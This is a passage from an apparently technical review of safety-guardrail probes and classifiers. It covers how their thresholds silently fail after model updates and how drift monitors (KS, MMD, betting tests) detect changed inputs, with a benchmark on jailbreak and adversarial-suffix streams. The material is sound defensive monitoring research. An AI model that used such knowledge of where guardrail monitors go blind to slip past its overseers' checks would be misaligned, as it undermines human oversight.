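The claim about how little noise it takes is much less convincing. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise of 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree. But their formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, while the embedding has a length of 1. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is about 31 degrees (arctan 0.60). One degree would be roughly right if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector. They also report that noise below 0.01 per coordinate reduced AUROC by less than 5 percent. Noise of 0.01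 turns an embedding by about 17 degrees, so a real change of one degree would probably do very little.

Even 31 degrees shouldn't be enough by the paper's own calculation. It takes a typical *s* of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would reverse only about 5 percent of such decisions. Standardisation may be the missing factor, because the classifier divides each coordinate of an embedding by that coordinate's standard deviation in the training data before classifying it. If a coordinate varies by only 0.005 between comments, noise of 0.02 becomes four standard deviations.

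A second type of simulated drift adds the same small vector to every embedding. This should change every comment's *s* by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact, but Sahoo and colleagues report that AUROC fell to about chance under this drift too. Either the experiment differed from the formula or something else went wrong, so the result needs replicating. The researchers also caution that real updates may not resemble their simulated drift.

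Experiments with real updates show smaller losses. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight language models to recognise content such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. AUROC fell below 0.70 in about one in seven fine-tuned cases, but the median loss after fine-tuning was only 0.04 to 0.06. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98 percent of the loss, because the information was usually still in the activations, but in a form the old probe could no longer use properly.

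### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

A stable AUROC offers little reassurance either. Suppose a guardrail's scores for harmless and harmful requests are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1 percent of harmless requests exceed. Then every score shifts by the same amount.

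| Change in all scores | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

AUROC doesn't change, because adding the same amount to every score keeps them in the same order. For a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, the upward shift raises the number of daily false alarms from 10,000 to 92,000, and users would soon complain. The downward shift lets almost two thirds of harmful requests through, and the only outward sign is that the guardrail raises fewer alarms, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

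The same upward shift multiplies the false positive rate by more when the threshold is stricter. If the developer had allowed 5 percent false positives, the shift would have raised the rate to 26 percent, about five times the target instead of nine.

A pass mark works the same way. Suppose students' correct marks are normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 3. Then 31 percent of students should fail. A scorer that marks everyone half a point too low would fail 50 percent, and one that marks everyone a full point too low would fail 69 percent, although both would rank the students correctly. Llama 3.1 70B's harsh grammar marks had errors of this size. Medical tests can fail this way too. *REDE* (2026) describes cancer tests based on gene activity that still ranked samples well in new groups of patients, but whose fixed cut-offs failed.

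Real changes rarely shift every score equally, but a small loss in ranking can still accompany a large change in decisions. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested a small language model that approves or blocks computer commands. Quantising the model lowered its AUROC from 0.895 to 0.830 and raised the share of dangerous commands it approved from about 41 percent to 89 percent. The model was already too unreliable to use before quantisation, but the drop in AUROC did little to show how much worse it became.

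A new threshold can recover most of the lost accuracy when all scores shift together, but much less when the scores become less informative. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared these two cases using artificial data. When all scores shifted together, AUROC did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91 percent of the loss after a large shift. In the other case, the scores became less informative because the difference between the two classes weakened relative to the noise, and a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37 percent of the loss.

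### Probes kept through real model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens to a fixed threshold when the language model underneath a guardrail changes. They trained linear probes on 4,000 requests, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless requests. They then replaced the language model with another public version and ran the same probes and thresholds on the same requests.

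The 18 comparisons covered 16 model updates. The first nine mostly involved replacing a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of those nine. The other nine comparisons mostly involved updates to models that already followed instructions. In these, the rate at least doubled in two, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its previous value in six.

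| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
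| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01 percent to 15.12 percent. (The table's 17.4 is higher than the ratio of these figures because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. None of the 18 probes met Duan's definition of stale, which was an AUROC that fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

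The last row shows the more dangerous failure. Detection fell by half while the AUROC hardly changed, much as in the artificial example where every score dropped by one. This was the only such case among the 18. It shows that an update can weaken a guardrail without warning, but one case can't establish how often this happens.

The difference between the two groups of updates is hard to interpret because the format of the requests differed as well as the kind of update. Shire and Kim gave both models the plain text of each request in the first group, but used each instruction-following model's own chat format in the second. They also had no registered rule for choosing the first nine comparisons. The second group is probably closer to what a company does when it upgrades a chatbot, so its failure rate of three in nine is a better guide, though a very rough one. All the models were open-weight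 and had at most about 9 billion parameters.

Updates that make a model safer may be particularly disruptive. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless requests towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run could give quite different figures.

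### Checking the threshold without new labels

A developer can detect this kind of failure without labelling new data by keeping the harmless requests used to set the threshold. After updating the model, the developer runs those requests through it and counts how many the probe flags.

Shire and Kim tested a version of this check that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored requests' scores. It treats the scores as normally distributed and estimates the fraction above the threshold. Suppose the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, and now have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. A threshold of 2.33 was 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean and is (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.3 = 1.41 standard deviations above the new one, so the estimated false-positive rate has risen from 1 percent to about 8 percent. The check raises an alarm if the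 estimate has at least doubled or at least halved.

The change in spread matters here, because the shift in the mean alone would have raised the rate to only 3.4 percent. Spread also mattered in the real updates. Shire and Kim used the changes in mean and spread to reconstruct the new false-positive rates in 63 comparisons from the second group of updates, covering several layers of each model. The reconstruction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90 percent of the comparisons, compared with 73 percent when they used only the mean. Where the rate had really moved, these figures fell to 77 percent with both and 41 percent with only the mean.

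They then compared several checks on 156 combinations of model layer and update from the first group. The false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of these.

| Check | Share of failures flagged | Share of harmless changes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC limits | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of stored requests flagged | 94% | 89% |
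| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 97% | 54% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, caught slightly more failures than the estimated rate. But it also raised an alarm for about 24 of the 53 harmless changes, compared with about five for the estimated rate. It responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, including among low scores far from the threshold. A team that got a false alarm after nearly half of all harmless updates would probably learn to ignore the alarms. The direct count did about as well as the estimate and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so most developers probably don't need anything more elaborate.

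The developer can also use the same stored requests to reset the threshold, by scoring them with the updated model and choosing a threshold that only 1 percent of them reach. In all nine comparisons in the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2 percent of its target. With 1,000 stored requests, the new threshold depends on about ten of them, so chance alone could leave the true rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.7 percent in a single case. The stored requests also have to resemble those the guardrail normally receives.

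Restoring the false-positive rate doesn't necessarily restore detection. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table of updates, the old threshold flagged 79 percent of harmful requests, but only because it flagged a large share of all requests. The new threshold flagged 35 percent of harmful requests, compared with 40 percent before the update. The developer would need a better probe to detect more of them at the same false-positive rate.

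Repairing the ranking doesn't restore the threshold either. Duan proposed a different repair, which learns to convert the updated model's activations back into the old model's and then applies the old probe. It fixed all 111 cases that needed fixing, as judged by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried one version of it on their first nine comparisons, AUROC remained good, but the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine.

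All these checks work because the requests stay the same while the model changes, but a new essay topic changes the requests and leaves the model the same. If a school runs last year's Mars essays through the unchanged scorer, they will get the same marks as last year, however badly the scorer handles essays about car-free cities. A lower pass rate on the new topic wouldn't prove that the scorer is failing, since the students may have written worse essays. Resetting the pass mark to restore last year's rate would assume that the new essays are no worse.

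A few labelled examples of the new inputs can replace that assumption. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested probes that estimate whether an AI system has watched enough of a video to answer a question about it. On new data, their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.76. On one outside benchmark, ECE reached 0.81 and the old threshold classified almost every video as ready. Where the share of ready videos had changed, the old threshold was on average 23 points less accurate than the best possible one, and choosing a new threshold from eight labelled videos closed 93 percent of that gap. But few of the videos were ready, and even the best threshold was at most 3 points more accurate than answering "not ready" every time. The probes' ranking was still useful for choosing between videos, but no threshold gave good yes-or-no decisions.

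## Can unfamiliar inputs be detected without human labels?

A developer can often detect that inputs have changed without labelling any of them, but can't tell from the inputs alone whether the change has made the scorer less accurate.

Detection covers two tasks. One is to flag a single strange input so that a person can check it before its score takes effect. The other is to notice that a whole stream of inputs has changed, even if each one looks ordinary. For example, if questions about chemistry homework, which a guardrail might often receive, suddenly make up a third of its traffic, the stream has changed although no single question is odd. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which someone copies a language model by sending it many queries. Each query is plausible, so the detector has to analyze a whole window of traffic.

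### Flagging a single input

The simplest measure is the scorer's own confidence. If a classifier gives class *k* the probability p(*k* | *x*), its **maximum softmax probability** is

max over *k* of p(*k* | *x*)

and the detector flags inputs for which this is low. This would fail for the toy scorer, which was more confident about essays on car-free cities than about Mars essays.

The **energy score** uses the numbers *f*ₖ that softmax converts into probabilities:

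E(*x*) = −T × log Σ e^(*f*ₖ(*x*)/T)

T is a constant, usually 1. A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a classifier with two classes produces the numbers 10 and 4 for one input, and 6 and 0 for another. The gap is 6 in both cases, so the softmax confidence is the same, 99.8 percent. The energies are about −10 and −6, and the higher energy of the second input suggests that it is less familiar.

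*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares softmax confidence with an energy score, using a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. When the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the energy score also accepted 33 percent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 51 percent for softmax confidence. The average AUROC was only slightly higher for energy, at 0.919 compared with 0.909, and it was lower on two of the six test collections.

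Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This often seems to happen, but training doesn't guarantee it. Adding the same amount to every *f*ₖ changes the energy without changing the probabilities, and the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities.

A third approach measures **distance in embedding space**. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes two common versions. If *z* is the embedding of a new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training embeddings, the Mahalanobis distance is

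d(*x*) = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

This is roughly the number of standard deviations between the input and the average training example, allowing for correlations. With several classes, the detector can use the distance to the nearest class. The other version uses the distance from *z* to its *k*-th nearest training example, which doesn't assume the distribution of embeddings has any particular shape.

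For the toy scorer, we can treat an essay's two counts, transitional phrases and topic words, as its embedding. Neighbouring Mars essays are 2.2 apart. The strongest car-free cities essay is 3.6 from the nearest Mars essay, so a nearest-neighbour detector could flag it. The detector would miss the weak Venus essay, which is 1.4 from the nearest Mars essay, even though its score is 1.2 points too high. Mahalanobis distance would work better here because the Venus essay breaks the Mars essays' pattern of two topic words for every transitional phrase.

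### Why fluent text can look normal

Unfamiliar text is harder to detect than these image examples suggest. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared softmax confidence with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model trained on familiar inputs. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance.

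| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in five categories | News in other categories | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews edited to reverse the verdict | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Pairs of sentences | Similar pairs, with "and true is true" added five times | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Confidence detected unfamiliar texts better when they belonged to classes the classifier had never seen, while perplexity did better when the subject changed but the signs of a positive or negative review did not. The classifier trained on short film reviews was slightly more accurate on business reviews (94.4 percent) than on film reviews (93.8 percent), so its high confidence on the business reviews was justified.

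More worryingly, neither measure detected the edited film reviews well. People had changed as few words as possible to reverse each review's verdict, so the reviews were still fluent and used much the same vocabulary. In the last row, the repeated phrase made the text more predictable, so the altered examples had lower perplexity than the real ones and appeared more normal.

Energy and embedding distance, which Arora and colleagues did not test, have the same weakness as confidence because all three depend on how the scorer's network represents the text. If the network represents an unfamiliar essay in nearly the same way as a familiar one, all three will look normal. This could happen with an essay about car-free cities that has the length, grammar and style of a typical Mars essay, if the scorer relies mainly on those features.

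A distance detector might also flag essays that the scorer marks correctly. Bexte and colleagues found that essays tended to cluster by topic in their scorer's embeddings, so such a detector might flag every essay on a new topic.

A classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar texts could often detect them easily. Arora and colleagues trained a simple one on word counts from familiar and unfamiliar texts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the edited reviews and almost 1 on the business reviews and the repeated phrases. A developer who can collect a batch of new inputs can train a similar classifier without knowing their correct scores, because the training labels only record which inputs are new.

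### Three tests for a changed stream

The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** compares two sets of scores:

1. Take a reference set of scores from a period when the scorer worked well, and a set of recent scores.
2. For each possible score, find the share of each set that is at or below it.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares. This is the test statistic, D.
4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a critical value. For two sets of *n* scores and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, this is about 1.36 × √(2/*n*).

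Suppose a school compares 100 unrounded scores from last year with 100 from this year, and the largest gap is at 3:

| Score | Last year, at or below | This year, at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 50% | 72% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 95% | 98% | 0.03 |

D is 0.22, above the critical value of 0.19, so the test raises an alarm. If there were only 50 essays from each year, the critical value would be 0.27 and a D of 0.22 would not raise an alarm. With a million from each, the critical value would be 0.002, so even a trivial difference would raise one. An alarm could also mean that the students are weaker, the task is harder, or the scorer is marking too harshly.

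**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** usually compares embeddings, so it can catch changes that leave the scores alone. It measures the similarity of two embeddings with a kernel such as

k(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

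If the inputs have not changed, old inputs resemble new ones about as much as inputs within each group resemble each other, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one group, 0.58 within the other and 0.45 between the two, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.28. To judge whether that is large, the developer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates MMD² each time. An alarm at the 5 percent level means that fewer than one shuffle in 20 gave a value as high.

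The third method trains a **domain classifier** to tell old inputs from new ones. The developer trains it on half of each set and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. With 100 test inputs, 59 or more correct answers would justify an alarm at the 5 percent level. The classifier can also pick out the inputs that look most typical of the new set, so people can inspect those first.

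Testing each feature separately can miss important changes. Suppose four new essays have 1, 2, 3 and 4 transitional phrases, as the Mars essays did, but 8, 6, 4 and 2 topic words. Each count has the same distribution as before, so separate KS tests on the two counts find nothing. Yet the toy scorer ranks the essays in reverse order, giving them 4.4, 3.8, 3.2 and 2.6 when they deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5. With enough such essays, MMD on both counts together could detect the change. Separate tests are much better suited to simpler changes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found a KS-based detector very suitable when the averages of all the features moved.

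### How many inputs the tests need

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of these methods. It tested them on a collection of handwritten digits and a collection of small photographs, and simulated ten kinds of change, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a change, averaged over all ten kinds.

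| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall ran a KS test on each probability produced by an ordinary image classifier, so developers can use a classifier they already have as the detector. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, probably because it had only half of that small sample to learn from.

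The averages combine very different detection rates for large and small changes. With 100 images, the best method detected 82 percent of large changes but only 14 percent of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected just over half of the small ones. If the same pattern holds for essays, a teacher with 30 of them would have little chance of noticing a small change.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced three of the original tests, with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. It then compared five tests on 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after adding artificial labels and changing how some of these labels depended on the inputs. The tests had access to the labels as well as the inputs.

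KS tests on each column raised an alarm at every point in the stream, whether or not anything had changed. The data included columns resembling identification numbers, which differed between the reference set and the rest regardless of the simulated change. A faster approximation of MMD, with a threshold set on unchanged data, detected 80 percent of the affected stretches when the change was strong and raised false alarms on 3.2 percent of unaffected ones. No test worked reliably when the change altered fewer than 0.6 percent of the labels.

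### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

A test's 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single run. If a school ran an independent test on each day's essays, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 days would be 51 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so the chance grows more slowly.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed how errors accumulate over repeated checks, using data streams whose distribution never changed. As each stream grew, they recalculated a lower limit for its average that should have been too high only 10 percent of the time. The limit met that target at any single sample size, but the share of streams in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10 percent.

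One remedy divides the permitted false-alarm rate among all the tests. If the total is 10 percent and the *i*-th test receives a share proportional to 1/*i*², the first gets 6.1 percent and the hundredth 0.0006 percent. Later tests therefore require very strong evidence to raise an alarm.

A calibrated threshold is usually less wasteful. The developer runs the monitor on many unchanged streams, records the highest value of the test statistic in each, and sets the threshold so that few of those values exceed it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used the 97th percentile of 50 such values. This method accounts for overlapping windows, but the threshold is only valid for streams about as long as those used in calibration. A threshold based on 50 streams is also imprecise, because it depends on the two or three highest values.

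Betting-style tests allow someone to check the result after every input. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains the idea as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new score *s*, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(*s* − μ)

where μ is the average score before any change and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before it sees *s*. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, or 1/0.05.

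Suppose μ is 0.2 and λ is 1. If every score rises to 0.5, each score multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and the wealth passes 20 after 12 inputs. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone checks.

A bet that began months before a change may have lost most of its wealth by the time the change arrives. The monitors in *E-detectors* (2022) therefore start a new bet at every step and combine the results. The usual guarantee is then weaker. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the monitor runs for at least 1,000 inputs on average before a false alarm. A service with a million requests a day might want a threshold of 30 million, which allows about one false alarm a month. In the example above, a bet that started when the scores rose would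 reach that threshold after 66 inputs. A strict threshold adds little delay when the change is large, but the delay can be much longer when the change is small.

The developer also has to decide what to bet on. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, built monitors that learn this from the data stream. Each monitor picks a time when a change might have happened, trains a classifier to separate earlier inputs from later ones, and bets that the next input will look like the later group. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 percent. A monitor that used a language model to propose possible changes learned to check whether a review mentioned ambience. It detected the change only slightly more slowly than a monitor that was given the true direction of the change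 from the start.

In practice, betting tests must estimate the true average score μ, which can raise the false-alarm rate. In Leong's simulations, the rate was at most 0.8 percent when the monitor used the true average, but reached 4.5 percent when it estimated the average from 500 scores. A KS test with a calibrated threshold also detected the change faster than betting in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and change when both used the same 500 reference scores.

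### A benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment applied the KS test to the scores of four safety classifiers. Two were fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, and the other two were Llama Guard 3 from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore
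- long conversations with harmful content somewhere inside
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules
- harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to mislead a classifier

Repeating this with 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs. Each had a control, a stream of 500 harmless prompts with no change. A run counted as a success only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised no alarm on the control.

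The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8 percent). It raised an alarm in every run, and the other 106 failed because of false alarms. In 68 runs the first alarm came before the change, and in 45 there was an alarm on the control; seven runs had both problems. False-alarm rates on the controls ranged from 2.0 to 9.5 percent, depending on the classifier. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the prompts in the controls were also used in setting the thresholds.

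The table shows how many changed prompts arrived, on average, before the alarm in successful runs.

| Change | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation (also DeBERTa) | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

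No classifier allowed the fastest detection of every change. The monitor detected paraphrases much sooner with the main DeBERTa model than with Llama Guard, but it detected adversarial suffixes later. A monitor tested on one guardrail may therefore be faster or slower on another.

The benchmark measures whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores. Leong points out that the results do not show that it can detect a loss of accuracy. The streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor would raise an alarm even if the guardrail scored every prompt correctly. The long conversations are an even less natural test, because the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, this left the classifiers only harmless text to score.

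The sudden switch also makes detection easier than it would be in most real traffic. In a separate simulation, Leong mixed a constant share of changed scores into the stream. The KS monitor needed a share of 20 percent to detect the change in at least 80 percent of streams. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed 4 percent but took about 930 prompts to raise an alarm.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can cause many false alarms. Leong tested the main DeBERTa classifier on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent.

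The mixed sample left out harmless prompts that the classifier had scored as unsafe, including 62 percent of the creative writing. Real traffic would include those prompts, so an uncalibrated monitor might do even worse. Recalibration is also risky, because if the guardrail already misjudges creative writing when the developer collects the new sample, the monitor will treat those errors as normal.

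### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

An alarm would be more useful if it sounded only when accuracy fell. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed such an alarm, which tests whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen amount, but it needs correct labels for at least some new inputs. They tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits, distorting the digits by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them, or moving them within the image. Moving the digits was the only distortion that consistently caused a serious drop in accuracy, though to a person it looks the least harmful of the three.

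A test that uses only inputs can't determine whether a change in them makes the model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs of the same objects from the other side. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. They also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were equivalent: the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference didn't reduce accuracy either, but an automatic monitor would have raised an alarm.

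*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to avoid such alarms by looking for signs of increased error instead of any change in the inputs. Without labels, though, errors can be detected only through the inputs or the model's outputs, and a change in the correct answers may affect neither. Pullu and colleagues tested this case with five families of artificial data streams, in which the rule for the correct label changed but the inputs did not. Tests on individual input features detected nothing in four of the families, and detected the change in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data had been generated. MMD detected the change in all five, but only because it was also given the labels.

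Similarly, if a school changes its rubric but the essays stay the same, an essay scorer gives every essay the same mark as before, with the same confidence, energy and embedding. The KS statistic is zero, and a domain classifier has no difference to learn. A test that uses only the essays and the scorer's output cannot detect the problem, however many marks are now wrong.

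## Can accuracy on new inputs be estimated without labels?

No one can work out a scorer's accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone. For example, if a scorer passes 60 of 100 new essays and fails the other 40, we can't tell from those counts how many of its decisions were correct.

- If every decision is correct, its accuracy is 100 percent.
- If the correct decision is always the opposite one, its accuracy is 0 percent.

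The essays, the scores and the scorer's confidence are identical in both cases, and any accuracy in between is also possible. A revised rubric is unlikely to reverse every decision, but it can easily reverse some of them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a more general result. Knowing the source data and its labels perfectly, along with the exact distribution of the new inputs, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs. An assumption about the shift must also leave only one possible P(y|x) for the new data. If two labelling rules were still possible, a classifier that followed one of them would be perfect under that rule and make mistakes under the other. So no method works for every kind of shift, and each depends on an assumption that unlabelled data can sometimes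 disprove but never confirm.

### Reweighting the old labels

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, so a given essay deserves the same mark as before and only the mix of essays has changed. Each labelled source example gets the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

and the estimated accuracy is the weighted share of correct decisions.

In the strong year group from earlier, 30 percent of essays deserved to fail. Transitional phrases were missing from 60 percent of those essays and 20 percent of the rest. A crude scorer that fails every essay without such phrases and passes the rest correctly scores 56 percent of the essays without them and 82 percent of the essays with them, or 74 percent overall. In a new batch, the share of essays without them rises from 32 to 50 percent. To match the new batch, old essays without transitional phrases get a weight of 0.50/0.32 = 1.56 and the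 others get 0.50/0.68 = 0.74, which gives an estimated accuracy of 69 percent.

Assuming label shift gives a different answer from the same data. If failing and passing essays each look the same as before, the scorer still fails 60 percent of essays that deserve to fail and 20 percent of those that deserve to pass. Since it fails half of the new essays, 75 percent of the new essays must deserve to fail (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5), and the scorer's accuracy is 65 percent. Covariate shift gives a similar accuracy but implies that only 37 percent of the new essays deserve to fail. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

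Importance weighting also requires the old and new inputs to overlap. If no Mars essay resembles an essay about car-free cities, there are no relevant old labels to reweight. Even with some overlap, a few examples can dominate the estimate. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 990 of 1,000 marked essays have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90, the effective sample size is about 12, so the estimate is roughly as uncertain as one based on 12 marked essays.

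### Working backwards from the share of flagged requests

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) presents a method for label shift that needs only a classifier's outputs. Its motivating example is medical diagnosis, where a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The classifier's error rates for sick and healthy patients then also stay the same, so the share of positive results can be used to estimate how common the disease has become.

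For a guardrail with harmful share *q*,

share flagged = detection rate × *q* + false-positive rate × (1 − *q*)

Suppose the guardrail flagged 80 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones in validation, and now flags 20 percent of all requests. The estimated share of harmful requests is then *q* = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14 percent. With more than two classes, the method requires solving a set of equations, which have a unique solution only if the table of error rates (the confusion matrix) is invertible. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as its error rates for each class are the same as in validation.

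This assumption is risky for a guardrail because people trying to get past it change how they phrase harmful requests. Suppose its detection rate has fallen to 40 percent without anyone noticing, and it still flags 20 percent of requests.

| | Estimate, assuming 80% detection | Truth, with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of requests | 14% | 33% |
| Harmful requests let through, as a share of all requests | 3% | 20% |
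| Guardrail's accuracy | 89% | 73% |

The estimate misses more than half of the harmful requests, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong. Whenever the guardrail flags between 10 and 80 percent of requests, the formula gives a harmful share between 0 and 100 percent, even if that share is wrong. If the guardrail flagged only 8 percent, the formula would give a negative share, which would show that an error rate had changed.

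### Counting confident decisions

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses the classifier's confidence instead of its error rates:

1. Run the classifier on labelled validation data and record its confidence in each decision.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the share that the classifier got wrong.
3. Run the classifier on the new inputs. The share below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

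One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on them. If the classifier is wrong on 20 percent of validation examples, and 20 percent have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 35 percent of new inputs fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 65 percent. The confidence levels don't have to be calibrated, but the estimate is correct only if the share of new inputs below the threshold equals the error rate on those inputs.

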